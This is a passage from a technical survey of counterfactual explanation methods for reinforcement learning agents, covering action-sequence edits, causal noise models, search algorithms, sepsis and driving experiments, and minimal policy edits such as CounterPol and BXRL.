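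This problem is the closest equivalent for action sequences to the minimum-edit problem for images. In one grid run, the agent had walked into a fire. With one change allowed, the method turned the agent back towards the start at the second step, so most alternative runs avoided the fire but none reached the goal. With two changes allowed, it kept the original action at that step and changed the action that had led into the fire, and more than 60% of runs reached the goal. The best pair of changes didn't include the best single change, so a greedy search that kept its first choice would have missed the best pair. The size of the explanation also depends on the foil, which is the alternative outcome being asked about. In this example, one change was enough to avoid the fire in most runs, but reaching the goal took two.

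The Gumbel-Max assumption often gave too small a number of changes, especially in the more predictable grid and the aircraft task, meaning that the changes would not be enough under some other model that fits the data equally well. The smaller number could still be right if Gumbel-Max is correct.

The robust number can be too large because the method bounds each probability separately, so its worst case may combine values that no single model produces. The method also needs a lot of data. In a test on the more predictable grid, the true expected return of a policy was 333. The bounds were 249 to 387 with exact transition probabilities, and 183 to 398 with estimates from 10,000 runs. The therapy study had 73 runs, although with five states it would need fewer than most of these environments. The researchers have not applied the method to those patients, and it may be unable to guarantee any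 improvement for them.

### When the alternative run goes somewhere else

In *Counterfactual Influence in Markov Decision Processes*, Kazemi, Lally and colleagues (2024) raise two other objections to the k-change method. First, the method repeats the recorded action wherever it makes no change, even if the alternative run has reached a state where that action makes little sense. An agent that avoids a wall by turning left earlier may still have to turn right at the step where the recorded run reached the wall, unless it uses another change.

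The second objection is that the recorded run may stop being relevant. Gumbel-Max gives each next state its own noise. If no next state is reachable in both the recorded and alternative runs, the recorded outcome provides no information about the noise that affects the alternative run. The counterfactual probabilities are then the same as the ordinary ones, and the explanation describes what tends to happen to anyone in that position. This limitation is specific to Gumbel-Max, and under other models the recorded outcome can still be informative in such cases.

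Kazemi and colleagues therefore require the alternative run to stay within a set number of steps of a point where the recorded run has some influence. This can exclude useful answers. In a simulated epidemic, one person out of ten is infected and the recorded policy does nothing for seven steps. Vaccinating the infected person at the first step would end the epidemic with a single change, because vaccination in this simulation removes them from the population. The method can return this answer without the restriction, but not under a strict one. The answer may not depend on this epidemic's chance events, but it is probably what a health official would most want to know.

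### The outcome and the choice

The recursion uses the recorded actions, the rewards and the counterfactual probabilities, but not the policy that produced the actions. Agents that take the same actions therefore get the same explanation, even if their reasons differ or one of them chose at random. For the therapy patient, the result shows that behavioural activation might have worked better at the 11th session, but it does not explain why the therapist chose restructuring.

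Few researchers have worked on explanations of this kind. Saulières counts six works that compare an agent's run with an alternative sequence. Two are by Tsirtsis and Gomez Rodriguez, and the second of these handles continuous states. In others, the user suggests the alternative actions, or an evolutionary algorithm searches for them.

Alternative runs can reveal something about a policy if the policy chooses the actions in them. Oberst and Sontag did this with 1,000 simulated sepsis patients. They trained a policy on records that left out blood glucose and diabetes. Standard estimates suggested it would do better than the simulated doctors, but it did worse. The researchers then replayed each patient's case with the policy choosing the treatments, and picked out the 10% who had died but would supposedly have lived under the policy. In one of these cases, the policy stopped all treatment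 while the patient's glucose was dangerously low. The model did not include glucose, so it predicted a quick discharge. The counterfactual was false, but checking it against the patient's full record exposed the fault.

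## What changes when states or actions are continuous?

The recursion for finding the best k changes fills in a table with an entry for every state, so it needs a short list of them. The therapy data had five levels of severity, but a patient in intensive care has a blood pressure, an oxygen level and other measurements that can take any value in a range, and a doctor can set a drip to any rate. Sorting these numbers into a few bands would make the table usable, but patients in the same band may respond differently to the same treatment.

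### Recovering the noise exactly

Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez (2023), in *Finding Counterfactually Optimal Action Sequences in Continuous State Spaces*, let the state be a list of real numbers but keep a finite set of actions. They assume a causal model that can run backwards. For a given state and action, each value of the noise leads to a different next state, so only one noise value is consistent with a recorded transition. Such a model is called bijective. It gives a single counterfactual state instead of a set of probabilities:

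s′ = g(s, a, g⁻¹(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}))

Here g⁻¹ recovers the noise from the observed transition, and g applies the same noise to the new state and action. In the experiments, g has the form h(s, a) + φ(s, a)·u, a prediction h plus the noise u multiplied by a scale φ. Suppose the model predicted an organ-failure score of 8, with a scale of 2, for the treatment a patient received, and the actual score was 10. The noise was then (10 − 8)/2 = 1. If the model predicts 6 with a scale of 1.5 for another treatment, the counterfactual score is 6 + 1.5 × 1 = 7.5.

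Because the counterfactual outcomes involve no randomness, the explanation can be one fixed list of actions. This certainty comes from the choice of model, though, and when the noise has several components, other bijective models can fit the same data and give different counterfactuals. Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez therefore use a narrower class of models, in which each feature of the state has its own noise component, and present a proof that the transition probabilities then determine the counterfactuals.

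The proof also assumes that higher noise pushes a feature in the same direction under every treatment. Suppose a patient's score is 8 + u under treatment A, where u is noise that is equally likely to be positive or negative. Under treatment B, the score could be 6 + u or 6 − u, and no data can distinguish these because both give the same spread of scores. But for a patient who scored 10 under A, the two formulas give counterfactual scores of 8 and 4. Under the same-direction assumption, a patient who did worse than most under one treatment would also have done worse than most under the other. This is plausible if some patients are generally frail, but not if the treatments suit different people.

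### Why the search becomes hard

The table saved work because many lists of actions lead to the same state, which the recursion has to solve only once. With real-valued states, almost every list leads to a different state.

Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez prove that the problem is NP-hard by reducing the partition problem to it. The partition problem is to decide whether a collection of whole numbers can be split into two groups with equal sums. For the numbers 3, 1 and 2, the state in the corresponding decision process holds a running total and the next number. The recorded action adds that number to the total, and the alternative action skips it. The reward is zero until the end, when it is minus the distance between the total and 3, which is half the sum of the numbers.

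The recorded run adds every number, reaches 6 and has a return of −3. Changing the first action skips the 3 and leaves 1 + 2 = 3, for a return of 0. A return of 0 is possible exactly when the numbers can be split into two groups with equal sums, so a fast method for finding the best actions would also solve the partition problem quickly.

This proof allows any number of changes. If changes are capped at a small fixed number, the number of lists grows only polynomially with the length of the run. For 12 steps, 25 actions and up to three changes, there are 3,079,585 lists, and a computer could try them all if the model runs quickly. The hardness result matters more for long explanations, which people would struggle to use anyway.

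### A* search with a bound on the future

The researchers use A*, a standard search algorithm, to avoid trying every list. It builds lists one action at a time. For each unfinished list, it adds the return so far to an upper bound on the return from the remaining steps, then extends the list with the highest sum. Suppose list X has a return of 6 so far and could gain at most 9 more, while list Y has a return of 8 and could gain at most 5 more. The search extends X first because its sum is 15 and Y's is 13. If X leads to a complete list with a return of 14, the search never has to extend Y.

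The bounds rely on a smoothness assumption. If two patients have similar measurements, receive the same treatment and have the same noise, their next measurements can be at most K times as far apart as their current ones. Similarly, C limits how fast the reward changes with the state. The best return still available from step t can then change by at most L_t per unit of distance between states, where

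L_t = C + K·L_{t+1}

and L_t equals C at the last step. The program first computes bounds for a sample of states, called anchors, which come from the recorded run and from 2,000 randomly altered versions of it. For any other state s, it uses

upper bound at s = min over anchors z of (upper bound at z + L_t × distance from z to s)

With C = 1 and K = 1.2, L_t is 1 at the last step, 2.2 one step earlier and 39.6 at the first of 12 steps. Bounds for early steps are therefore loose unless an anchor lies close by.

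In tests with 12 steps and up to three changes, the search did about as much work as trying 7,355 lists, excluding the computation of the bounds. A smoother model makes the search faster but may miss sudden deteriorations. The model Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez used had a 6% lower log-likelihood than their best model without the smoothness restriction, which means it fit the data less well. A* always returns the best list for the model it is given, but in the worst case it takes as long as trying every list.

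### The sepsis patients

The experiments applied the method to hospital records of 15,992 patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Each record covered 10 to 20 periods of four hours. The state had 13 features, including vital signs and the SOFA score, which rises as organs fail. The 25 actions combined five levels of intravenous fluid with five levels of vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. The reward was the negative of the SOFA score.

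With up to three changes, the median patient's total SOFA score would have been 5% lower. For 176 patients, about 1%, it would have been at least 15% lower. The researchers conclude that most treatment was close to optimal even in hindsight, and suggest that experts review those 176 cases. In one of them, with a 19.9% improvement, the method's alternative treatment used more fluid early on and later replaced some of it with vasopressors. This is plausible because other evidence links early fluids to lower mortality in septic shock, but the researchers call the case anecdotal.

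The estimated improvements may be too large, because a search that picks the best of three million lists tends to pick one whose benefits the model overestimates. The method also assumes that no unrecorded factor influenced both the doctors' choices and the patients' recovery. Clinicians have not yet evaluated the explanations, and the researchers list this evaluation as future work.

### Measuring changes to continuous actions

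Counting changes stops being useful when actions are continuous. Raising an insulin dose from 0.030 to 0.031 units counts as one change, and so does doubling it. Dong, Zhang and Feng (2025), in *Counterfactual Explanations for Continuous Action Reinforcement Learning*, instead add up the relative size of the changes:

D = Σ |a_t − a′_t| / (|a_t| + δ)

where a_t is the recorded action, a′_t the new one and δ a small constant that prevents division by zero. Ignoring δ, doubling one dose gives a distance of 1, but so does raising each of 20 doses by 5%. The distance therefore doesn't favour explanations with few changes. When the recorded action is zero, δ determines the result. If δ were 0.001, going from no insulin to 0.01 units would add 10, as much as doubling ten doses.

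The stated problem is to find the smallest D that gives a higher return than the recorded run. This often has no solution, because if a slightly larger dose helps slightly, half that increase probably helps too, and so does half of that. In practice, the method maximises the return minus λD, so the weight λ determines how large the change will be.

In another version of the problem, the agent must follow a set policy in certain states. For example, a prescription might require 0.03 units of insulin at every step while blood glucose is below 100 mg/dL. The program follows the prescription below that level and the learned policy otherwise.

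The actions come from a policy trained with TD3, an existing reinforcement learning algorithm for continuous actions.

1. Pick a recorded run and start the simulator from its first state.
2. Let the policy act for the same number of steps, with some random noise so that it tries new actions.
3. Subtract λD from the last reward.
4. Train two networks to predict the return from each state and action. Use the lower of their two predictions as a guard against overestimates.
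5. Every few rounds, adjust the policy towards actions with higher predicted returns. Return to step 1.

One policy can then provide alternatives for a set of recorded runs, and nobody needs to specify a causal model. But the policy's input includes only the current state, not the recorded actions it should stay close to. If two recorded runs take different actions in similar states, the policy can't stay close to both.

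The method also drops the requirement that chance events stay the same. Each alternative is a new run from the same starting state, so its return may be higher because of luck. An alternative with a higher return shows that a better run was possible, but not that the changed actions would have improved the recorded run.

### Insulin doses and moon landings

Dong and colleagues tested the method on a simulator of type 1 diabetes and on Lunar Lander, a simple game about landing a spacecraft on a pad. In one example, an hour of insulin treatment had a return of 12.8, and an alternative with D = 1.13 had a return of 13.7. That D would mean a change of about 6% per dose if it were spread evenly over 20 doses.

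For each recorded run, the researchers generated ten alternatives and checked whether any had a higher return. The table shows how often at least one did in Lunar Lander. In the middle two rows, a fixed policy took over whenever the spacecraft's sideways speed was low.

| Source of the alternatives | One gravity level | Three gravity levels |
|---|---|---|
| New policy, no constraint | 81% | 82% |
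| New policy, original policy at low sideways speed | 65% | 54% |
| New policy, engines off at low sideways speed | 31% | 42% |
| Original policy, run again | 61% | 50% |

A higher return is weak evidence because, as the last row shows, rerunning the original policy produced a better run at least half the time. The new policy without constraints still did clearly better than these reruns. Switching the engines off did worse than the reruns, probably because that constraint prevents useful corrections.

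The researchers also compared what each method gained for the size of its changes. The new policy won a comparison if its advantage in return over the rerun, expressed as a ratio, exceeded the corresponding ratio of distances. Without constraints, it won 38% of the Lunar Lander comparisons with one gravity level and 94% with three. For diabetes, it won 67% with one simulated patient and 86% with three, but these figures fell to 0% and 41% when the original policy had to control the low-glucose states. The tests used only 12 recorded runs for Lunar Lander and 18 for diabetes, and no people judged the explanations.

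### Searching for a way to avoid failure

People often want to know how to avoid one particular event, such as a crash, rather than how to raise a return. A counterfactual state can be misleading here. It may show that a car would not have crashed in the left lane, even though another vehicle was blocking that lane. Gajcin and Dusparic (2024), in *ACTER*, look back a fixed number of steps from a failure and search for other actions that would have prevented it. Their method, also called ACTER, works with discrete or continuous actions and uses five criteria:

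- Validity: the new actions avoid the failure under the same chance events.
- Proximity: the new actions are close to the old ones, measured by the share that differ or, for continuous actions, the average difference.
- Sparsity: few actions change.
- Certainty: the new actions would also avoid the failure under other chance events, such as different behaviour by nearby drivers.
- Recency: the changes come shortly before the failure.

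The published formula for recency gives every step the same weight, but the scaling and the reported scores suggest that a change i steps before the failure should have weight i. With a five-step window, changing the last action would then score 1/15 and changing the first would score 5/15, where lower is better.

ACTER requires validity and treats the other four as separate objectives, using the evolutionary algorithm NSGA-II. The algorithm starts with lists of actions that are random variations on the failed ones. In each generation, it combines and mutates these lists, then ranks the old and new ones together. A list ranks below another that is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. Among equally ranked lists, the algorithm keeps those that are least like the others. Suppose one list changes the last action and works 60% of the time, while another changes an earlier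 action and works 90% of the time. Each is better on a different objective, so neither ranks below the other and the user can see both.

Because ACTER looks for varied edits, it doesn't guarantee that the smallest one is among its results. It also needs an environment that can replay a run with the same chance events.

### Crashes and dead tomato plants

Gajcin and Dusparic collected 247 crashes by an agent driving on a simulated motorway and 62 failures by an agent growing a tomato plant. They compared ACTER with methods that select one important moment, such as the one where the agent was least certain, and try other actions there.

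ACTER found a way to avoid 89% of the crashes, compared with 53% for the best of the other methods. When other vehicles behaved differently, its solutions still worked 85% of the time, compared with 61% to 76% for the other methods. Its solutions changed 1.5 of the last five actions on average, while the other methods could change only one. For the tomato plants, ACTER found a solution every time, and two of the simpler methods did so at least 90% of the time. The paper describes ACTER's solutions as the most robust in both tasks, but every method that found solutions for the plants, including ACTER, scored 0.0 on certainty.

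The motorway task is small enough for an exact search. With five possible actions and a five-step window, there are only 20 ways to change one action and 160 ways to change two. Testing sequences in order of how many actions they change would find the true minimum. Testing all 3,125 sequences would show whether the 11% of crashes for which ACTER found no solution were unavoidable within the window or ACTER missed a solution.

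Sixty people then took part in a study of the motorway crashes. Each saw ten crashes with explanations. Half got ACTER's full explanations, and the other half were told only which action to change. Everyone then saw nine crashes without explanations and had to say which action to change and what to do instead.

The group with full explanations picked the right action 42.6% of the time and the right correction 17.0% of the time. The other group scored 42.2% and 18.5%, so the replacement actions made no measurable difference to accuracy. Yet people who saw them rated the explanations significantly more useful, detailed and actionable, and felt more confident that they understood the agent. Gajcin and Dusparic find this worrying because people may rely on an agent they don't understand.

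The study had no group without explanations, so it can't show whether being told which action to change helped. The task may also have been unsuitable, because the right correction for a crash depends on where the other cars are. Learning that the agent should have slowed down in one crash may not help with the next. A fairer test might be to ask people about the same crash that the explanation describes.

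### Replaying the same luck in pictures

These methods use either a model of a few measurements or a hand-built simulator. Neither may exist for an agent that sees only images. A learned world model could replace the simulator, but an ordinary one samples new random events each time it runs, so an obstacle in the recorded run may be missing from the counterfactual run.

*Look Back* (Kim, Abbasov and colleagues, 2026) solves part of this problem with a diffusion world model. Like the diffusion models that edit photographs, it produces an image by removing noise, but it also takes the preceding frames and an action as input. The version used here adds no randomness while removing the noise, so the same starting noise, frames and action always give the same next frame. The program replays a moment with a different action in three steps.

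1. Take the recorded next frame and run the noise removal in reverse, using the recorded action, to find the starting noise that would have produced it.
2. Replace the action.
3. Generate a new frame from the same noise.

Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez use the same calculation for patients, with vital signs instead of a picture. For a longer run, the program recovers the noise for each recorded frame and reuses it at the same step of the alternative run.

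The method was built to train agents. If an agent jumps and does well, the result may be due to the jump or to an easy stretch of the game. Comparing the jump with other actions under the same chance events helps separate the two causes.

### The dinosaur game

Kim and colleagues tested this on Chrome Dino, a browser game in which a dinosaur must get past cacti and birds. They changed the game so that some obstacles require jumping, some ducking and some standing still. Their model learned from 150,000 recorded decisions and predicts each frame from the previous eight.

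The counterfactual version kept the obstacles much closer to the recorded ones. In the part of the screen where new obstacles appear, its average error was 2.34 brightness levels out of 255, compared with 9.57 for the same model with new noise. Both versions almost always showed the dinosaur taking the requested action.

Errors build up when the model generates one frame after another. The table shows results for runs of eight decisions, by the number of steps the program used to reverse the noise removal.

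| Steps | Frames with a missing or invented obstacle | Relative running time |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 34.4% | 0.55 |
| 10 | 9.9% | 1 |
| 20 | 3.9% | 1.86 |

The recovered noise should describe only chance events, but a classifier could identify the agent's original action from it 98% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing. This information didn't seem to reach the new frames. A classifier that saw them identified the original action 53.4% of the time, and one that saw only the preceding frame and the new action did so 54.8% of the time.

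Agents trained with the counterfactual model hit 3.8% of obstacles in the real game, compared with 7.9% for those trained with the ordinary world model and 3.3% for those trained with exact replays from the game. The ordinary model's results varied so much over 15 training runs that one failed run could account for most of its disadvantage.

### Could it replace the simulator?

The model could probably support a search like ACTER's in this game. Suppose a run ends in a crash after 20 decisions. With three actions, there are 40 ways to change one decision, and testing them all requires 420 generated frames. At ten network runs per frame, plus 200 to recover the noise, the search would need 4,400 network runs. Kim and colleagues used 6,400 for each training update, which took about 45 seconds on one graphics processor, so the search might take about half a minute. Testing changes to two decisions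 would take longer, but still only minutes.

The missing obstacles are a bigger problem for explanation than for training. Training averages over many runs, so occasional errors matter less. But a search for a way to avoid a crash would readily select a run in which the model had wrongly removed the cactus. Greedy patch search can exploit a classifier's erratic responses in the same way. In Chrome Dino, one could check each result against the recording, since the dinosaur's actions don't affect which obstacles appear. On a real road, other drivers react to the car's actions, so a difference from the recording may be correct.

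Explanations also depend more on the choice of causal model than training does. Kim and colleagues prove that, for training, any causal model with the right transition probabilities gives the correct learning signal on average. But explaining why a particular run failed requires the right counterfactual for that run, and several models may fit the same recordings yet give different counterfactuals. Chrome Dino is an easy case because each new obstacle is visible in the next frame. If the recording doesn't reveal something that matters, such as whether another driver would have given way, recovering the noise won't reveal it either.

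The model can also apply recovered noise to a situation that differs from the recorded one. One could remove a cactus from the eight input frames and let the game continue with the same later obstacles, which would help researchers edit what an agent sees and follow the consequences. However, Kim and colleagues did not test edited frames, and the model learned only from real ones. The model also needs whole pictures as input, so a generated counterfactual state could serve as a starting point if it included all eight frames, but an edited feature map could not.

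## Can the smallest edit be made to the policy itself?

Some complaints about an agent concern its habits. For example, a car may drive too close to other vehicles on most of its journeys, and no single frame or crash explains that. An explanation could instead describe how the policy would have to change for this habit to become rare. Finding the smallest such change is another minimum-edit problem, in which the size of the edit is a distance between two policies.

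### Keeping a bad outcome under a limit

In *Counterfactual Strategies for Markov Decision Processes*, Kobialka, Gerlach and colleagues (2025) start from a policy that reaches a bad outcome too often and look for the closest policy that keeps the probability of that outcome under a limit. In their running example, a client applies for a bank loan without asking for a consultation first. The bank approves half of the correctly completed forms and sends the rest back for changes, after which the client gives up 70% of the time. Overall, the client ends up without a loan in 41.1% of cases.

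Changing one decision is enough to bring the probability of ending up without a loan down to 20%. If the client gives up 14% of the time when the form comes back, the probability falls to 19.8%. The bank's decisions stay fixed because the search may change only actions the client controls.

The search needs no structural causal model because it concerns how often something would happen over many runs, which the ordinary transition probabilities determine. The "counterfactual policies" that Lally and colleagues compute are different because they choose replacement actions for one recorded run.

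### Three distances between policies

Let π be the original policy, π′ the new one and π(a|s) the probability of action a in state s. The change in state s is

Δ(s) = ½ Σ_a |π(a|s) − π′(a|s)|

With two actions, this is the amount of probability that moves from one to the other. Kobialka and colleagues combine the changes in three ways:

- d₀ is the number of states in which the policy changes.
- d₁ is the average change over all states.
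- d∞ is the largest change in any state.

For the loan client, d₀ is 1, d∞ is 0.56, and d₁, which is averaged over the four states in which the client has a choice, is 0.14. Changing two other decisions as well would lower d∞ to about 0.51 but raise d₀ to 3.

An invented example with two states shows that the choice of distance can decide the explanation. A delivery robot crosses an icy bridge on 60% of its trips and goes down a steep lane on the other 40%. In both places it hurries with probability 0.9, and when it hurries it falls half the time, so it falls on 45% of trips. The owner wants it to fall on at most 30%.

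| New policy | d₀ | d₁ | d∞ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hurry on the bridge with probability 0.4 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Hurry in the lane with probability 0.15 | 1 | 0.375 | 0.75 |
| Hurry in both places with probability 0.6 | 2 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

All three policies reduce falls to exactly 30%. The bridge edit has the smallest average change, the edit to both places has the smallest maximum change, and the first two rows tie on the number of changed states. The owner would also draw different conclusions from the three policies, since "it should slow down on the bridge" suggests a local fault, while "it should be a little more careful everywhere" suggests a general tendency to go too fast.

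The options differ more when there are more states. If the robot had ten equally busy places, an average change of 0.3 could mean that it stops hurrying in three of them and cuts back from 0.9 to 0.6 in a fourth, or that it cuts back from 0.9 to 0.6 in all ten.

Kobialka and colleagues minimise a weighted sum of the three distances, with every weight set to 1 in their experiments. This favours changing few states, because each extra state adds 1 to the sum, while d₁ and d∞ cannot exceed 1. In the robot example, the sum is 1.75 for the bridge edit and 2.6 for the edit to both places, so the bridge edit is preferred. If only the weight on d∞ were raised, it would have to exceed 5.25 before the edit to both places had the lower sum.

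### Solving the problem

If γ is the limit, the problem is to

minimise r₀d₀ + r₁d₁ + r∞d∞ over π′, subject to q(s₀) ≤ γ

where r₀, r₁ and r∞ are the weights, s₀ is the starting state and q(s) is the probability of reaching the bad outcome from state s. These probabilities depend on one another:

q(s) = Σ_a π′(a|s) Σ_s′ P(s′|s, a) q(s′)

Both π′ and q are unknown, so the equation multiplies unknowns together. The researchers prove that this makes the problem nonconvex, so a solution better than all its neighbours may still not be the best. Problems of this general class are hard, but nonconvexity alone doesn't establish the researchers' conclusion that no fast algorithm exists.

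They used a commercial solver on four sets of records: one from a service that tests programming skills, two of bank loan applications, and one of 10,000 Spotify listening sessions. A learning program turned each set into one or more MDPs. For Spotify, the bad outcome was a session of fewer than 15 songs. They started from ten random policies for each MDP and tried eleven limits for each policy.

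The solver finished all 330 problems from the first three sets, which had 64 to 158 states, and never took much more than five seconds. For 30 of them, it showed that no policy could meet the limit.

The Spotify models were much larger, averaging between about 5,700 and 14,900 states according to the extended version of the paper. Of 11,000 problems, 7,000 were trivial because the starting policy already met the limit. Of the other 4,000, the solver proved that 1,950 had no solution and ran out of time on 2,004 after half an hour each. It found counterfactual policies for only 46, and proved that 20 of these required the smallest possible edit. The researchers conclude that the method is efficient for models with up to 10,000 states, but few of their results at that size involve an edit.

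The answers can also be awkward to follow. A person who applies for one loan can't give up 14% of the time. "Never give up when the form comes back" is clearer advice and lowers the probability of ending up without a loan to 14.5%, but it is a larger edit (0.7 instead of 0.56). The smallest edit changes the policy only enough to meet the limit, so it tends to produce odd probabilities. The researchers have not tested the advice on people.

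### Neural agents and a target return

A policy stored in a neural network may face far too many states to write an equation for each. Deshmukh and colleagues (2023), in *Counterfactual Explanation Policies in RL*, introduced CounterPol, which uses gradients instead. The user names a target return R, which can be higher or lower than the agent's current return. The method then minimises

|J(π) − R| + k·D_KL(π₀‖π)

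where J(π) is the expected return of the new policy, π₀ is the original and k is a weight. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, D_KL, measures how far the new action probabilities are from the old ones. In a single state it is

Σ_a π₀(a|s) log(π₀(a|s) / π(a|s))

and CounterPol averages it over the states that the new policy visits. A change in a busy state therefore counts for more than the same change in a quiet one, whereas d₁ treats them equally.

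For the delivery robot, the bridge edit has a KL divergence of 0.33, and the edit to both places has a divergence of 0.23. The divergence grows faster than the change, so minimising it favours many small changes over one large one. The robot's owner would therefore get the edit to both places as the explanation, whereas minimising Kobialka and colleagues' sum would produce the bridge edit.

The algorithm is close to ordinary training:

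1. Copy the original policy.
2. Run the copy for several episodes, usually ten, and average the returns.
3. Stop if the average is close enough to the target.
4. Otherwise, adjust the copy's weights to move the return towards the target and reduce the KL penalty.
5. After every ten adjustments or so, replace π₀ in the penalty with the current copy. Return to step 2.

Deshmukh and colleagues added the last step because the penalty could otherwise keep the policy too close to the original to reach the target. But this step weakens the claim that the change is minimal. After the first replacement, the penalty measures the distance from a recent copy, so many small changes can add up to a large difference from the original.

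In CartPole, a game about balancing a pole on a cart, it took an average of 1,340 replacements to lower one agent's return from 368 to about 250, but only 108 to lower it to about 50. CounterPol came close to the target return in all 27 combinations of agent and target across three simple environments, but the results table doesn't give the final policy's distance from the original.

Deshmukh and colleagues also prove that when the target is the highest possible return, their objective is the same as that of trust-region methods, which are common training algorithms that limit how much each update can change the policy. They present this as a new way to understand training. It also means that, for an ambitious target, the explanation is roughly the same as training the agent further and comparing the new policy with the old one.

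The results are easiest to judge by watching the agents. In the moon-landing game, an agent with an average return of 50 started slowly, fell quickly after the halfway point and landed near the right-hand flag. With a target return of 100, it came down at a steady speed and landed further left, between the flags. With a target of 0, it started fast, went into free fall and landed outside the flags. A two-legged walking agent originally knelt on its right leg. It became upright and faster with a high target, but knelt more and dragged itself along with a low one.

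### A measured behaviour instead of a return

Return is a blunt target, because an agent can often gain the same number of points in several ways. Someone who is worried about collisions would rather ask about collisions. In March 2026, Rachum, Amitai and colleagues (2026), in *BXRL*, proposed replacing the return with a behaviour measure, m(π), which is any function that turns a policy into a number. The objective becomes

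|m(π) − m*| + k·D_KL(π₀‖π)

where m* is the level the user asks about.

Their example comes from a simulated four-lane motorway. They picked six situations in which the agent steered left, steered right or accelerated, and crashed two steps later. The collision measure is the average probability that a policy chooses the same action as the agent did in those situations. It can be calculated from the policy's output for these six fixed inputs, without running the simulator.

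Rachum and colleagues imagine an explanation of how to lower the measure from 0.7 to 0.1. The policy would have to brake instead of accelerating when another car is close ahead, and would stay almost the same in other situations. They haven't implemented the method, so this is the kind of explanation they hope it would produce.

They warn that several policies may be equally close to the original, and that the search's starting point may determine which one it returns. In the robot example, if the bridge and the lane were equally busy, an edit to either one alone would be equally small by all three of Kobialka and colleagues' distances, and an owner who saw only one of these edits might wrongly blame the bridge.

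They also warn that k needs tuning for each task. Deshmukh and colleagues used values from 1 to 100,000 across their five environments. A user who sees a large change can't easily tell whether the target required it or the weight was too low.

Avoiding the simulator also has a disadvantage. A network might learn to brake in the six chosen situations but still accelerate in others that look much the same, which would lower the measure without preventing many crashes. Such a change would be like an adversarial example for the policy. Rachum and colleagues recognise a related difficulty with overtaking. One policy may pull out 20 metres behind the next car and another at 10 metres, so a measure based on the first policy's distance would miss overtaking by the second. An explanation of collisions should therefore include a check in the simulator that the new policy crashes less.

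### Asking about a particular alternative

Users may already have an alternative in mind, and *TalkToAgent* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, September 2025) lets them ask about it in ordinary language. A group of language models interprets the question, runs the alternative in a simulator and explains the result. The test system has two pumps and four connected tanks, and the agent has to keep the water in the two lower tanks at set levels.

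The user can ask about three kinds of alternative. The first holds an action for a period, such as keeping a pump at 2.5 volts for 200 seconds, which covers ten of the agent's decisions. The second changes the style of control. For "more conservative" behaviour, the program moves each new voltage only part of the way towards the agent's choice:

new voltage = previous new voltage + α × (agent's voltage − previous new voltage)

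With α = 0.3, if the agent jumps from 2 volts to 4 and stays there, the conservative version goes to 2.6 volts and then 3.02. The third kind replaces the agent with an entirely different strategy, such as a controller that only switches between two settings. A language model writes the code for the new strategy.

None of these changes has to be small. CounterPol searches for a policy that produces a given result, while TalkToAgent takes a policy from the user and shows its result. For instance, when one lower tank's level first moved the wrong way, a user could ask what would happen if the pumps did the opposite. That tank improved immediately, but the other lower tank and overall control got worse. These side effects give a reason why the agent didn't choose the obvious alternative.

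With its best model and a few examples in the prompt, TalkToAgent picked the right type of explanation for 97.5% of 90 test questions. The tests didn't measure whether plant operators understood the agent better. In a version left to future work, the user would name a desired outcome and the system would find the actions or policy to produce it. That would be closer to a minimum-edit search.

### Does a different policy explain the original one?

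When researchers edit a photograph, the classifier stays the same, so the edit shows what it responds to. Editing a policy, however, replaces the thing people want explained. One can object that the result describes a different agent and does little to explain why the original acted as it did. For example, learning that the loan client should have given up less often doesn't tell us why the client was impatient.

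Rachum and colleagues cite the philosopher Peter Lipton's Difference Condition, under which an explanation of why P happened rather than Q should name a cause that is part of P's history and absent from Q's. For example, a cigarette thrown into the hay explains why one barn burned down and its neighbour didn't, but oxygen doesn't, because both barns had it.

By this test, a policy edit can explain an outcome. If a car crashes often because it accelerates when others are close, and a policy that differs only in this respect rarely crashes, the acceleration is a cause of the crashes. The edit doesn't explain why the car accelerates. With a behaviour measure, the explanation can become circular, because the collision measure is by definition the probability of choosing those actions.

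The motorway agent's training gives a better answer to the second question. The agent first learned to avoid crashes by driving slowly in the right-hand lane. After about four million steps, it began driving faster and crashing more often because the reward for speed outweighed the penalties. An edited policy wouldn't reveal this history. Rachum and colleagues also suggest adapting methods that trace a behaviour to particular training experiences, which would be a more direct way to look for its causes.

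Deshmukh and colleagues defend policy edits on practical grounds. Their counterfactual policies keep the original's main characteristics, so people can compare two versions of the same agent and learn from the differences how to improve it and what to avoid. Developers may need this information. Comparing policies can also reveal preferences built into them. Gajcin and Dusparic describe a method that compares two agents trained with different rewards, filters out disagreements caused by differences in ability, and reports which kinds of state each agent prefers.

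People seem to want explanations at the policy level. In *Contrastive Explanations for Reinforcement Learning in terms of Expected Consequences* (2018), 82 people compared sample explanations and preferred those about the agent's policy to those about only its next action. However, the task was so simple that the next action may have needed no explanation.

There is less evidence that describing a policy by its differences makes it easier to understand. Narayanan, Lage and Doshi-Velez (2022), in *(When) Are Contrastive Explanations of Reinforcement Learning Helpful?*, taught people a simple rule for moving through a maze. Participants then predicted another agent's moves from a decision tree. Some trees described the agent completely, while others gave only its differences from the rule and marked the rest as the same.

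The difference-based trees never did significantly better, even when they were about half the size of the complete ones. When both trees were large, people answered faster with the complete one. The researchers suspect that keeping the known rule in mind takes effort, and that differences might help more with policies too complicated to describe in full.

A neural agent is usually that complicated, but its users don't start with a rule they have memorised, so they have to understand the original and the difference at the same time. Narayanan and colleagues also mention a study in which highlighting the disagreements between two agents helped people pick the better one. Policy edits may therefore be more useful for choosing or improving an agent than for predicting what it will do.
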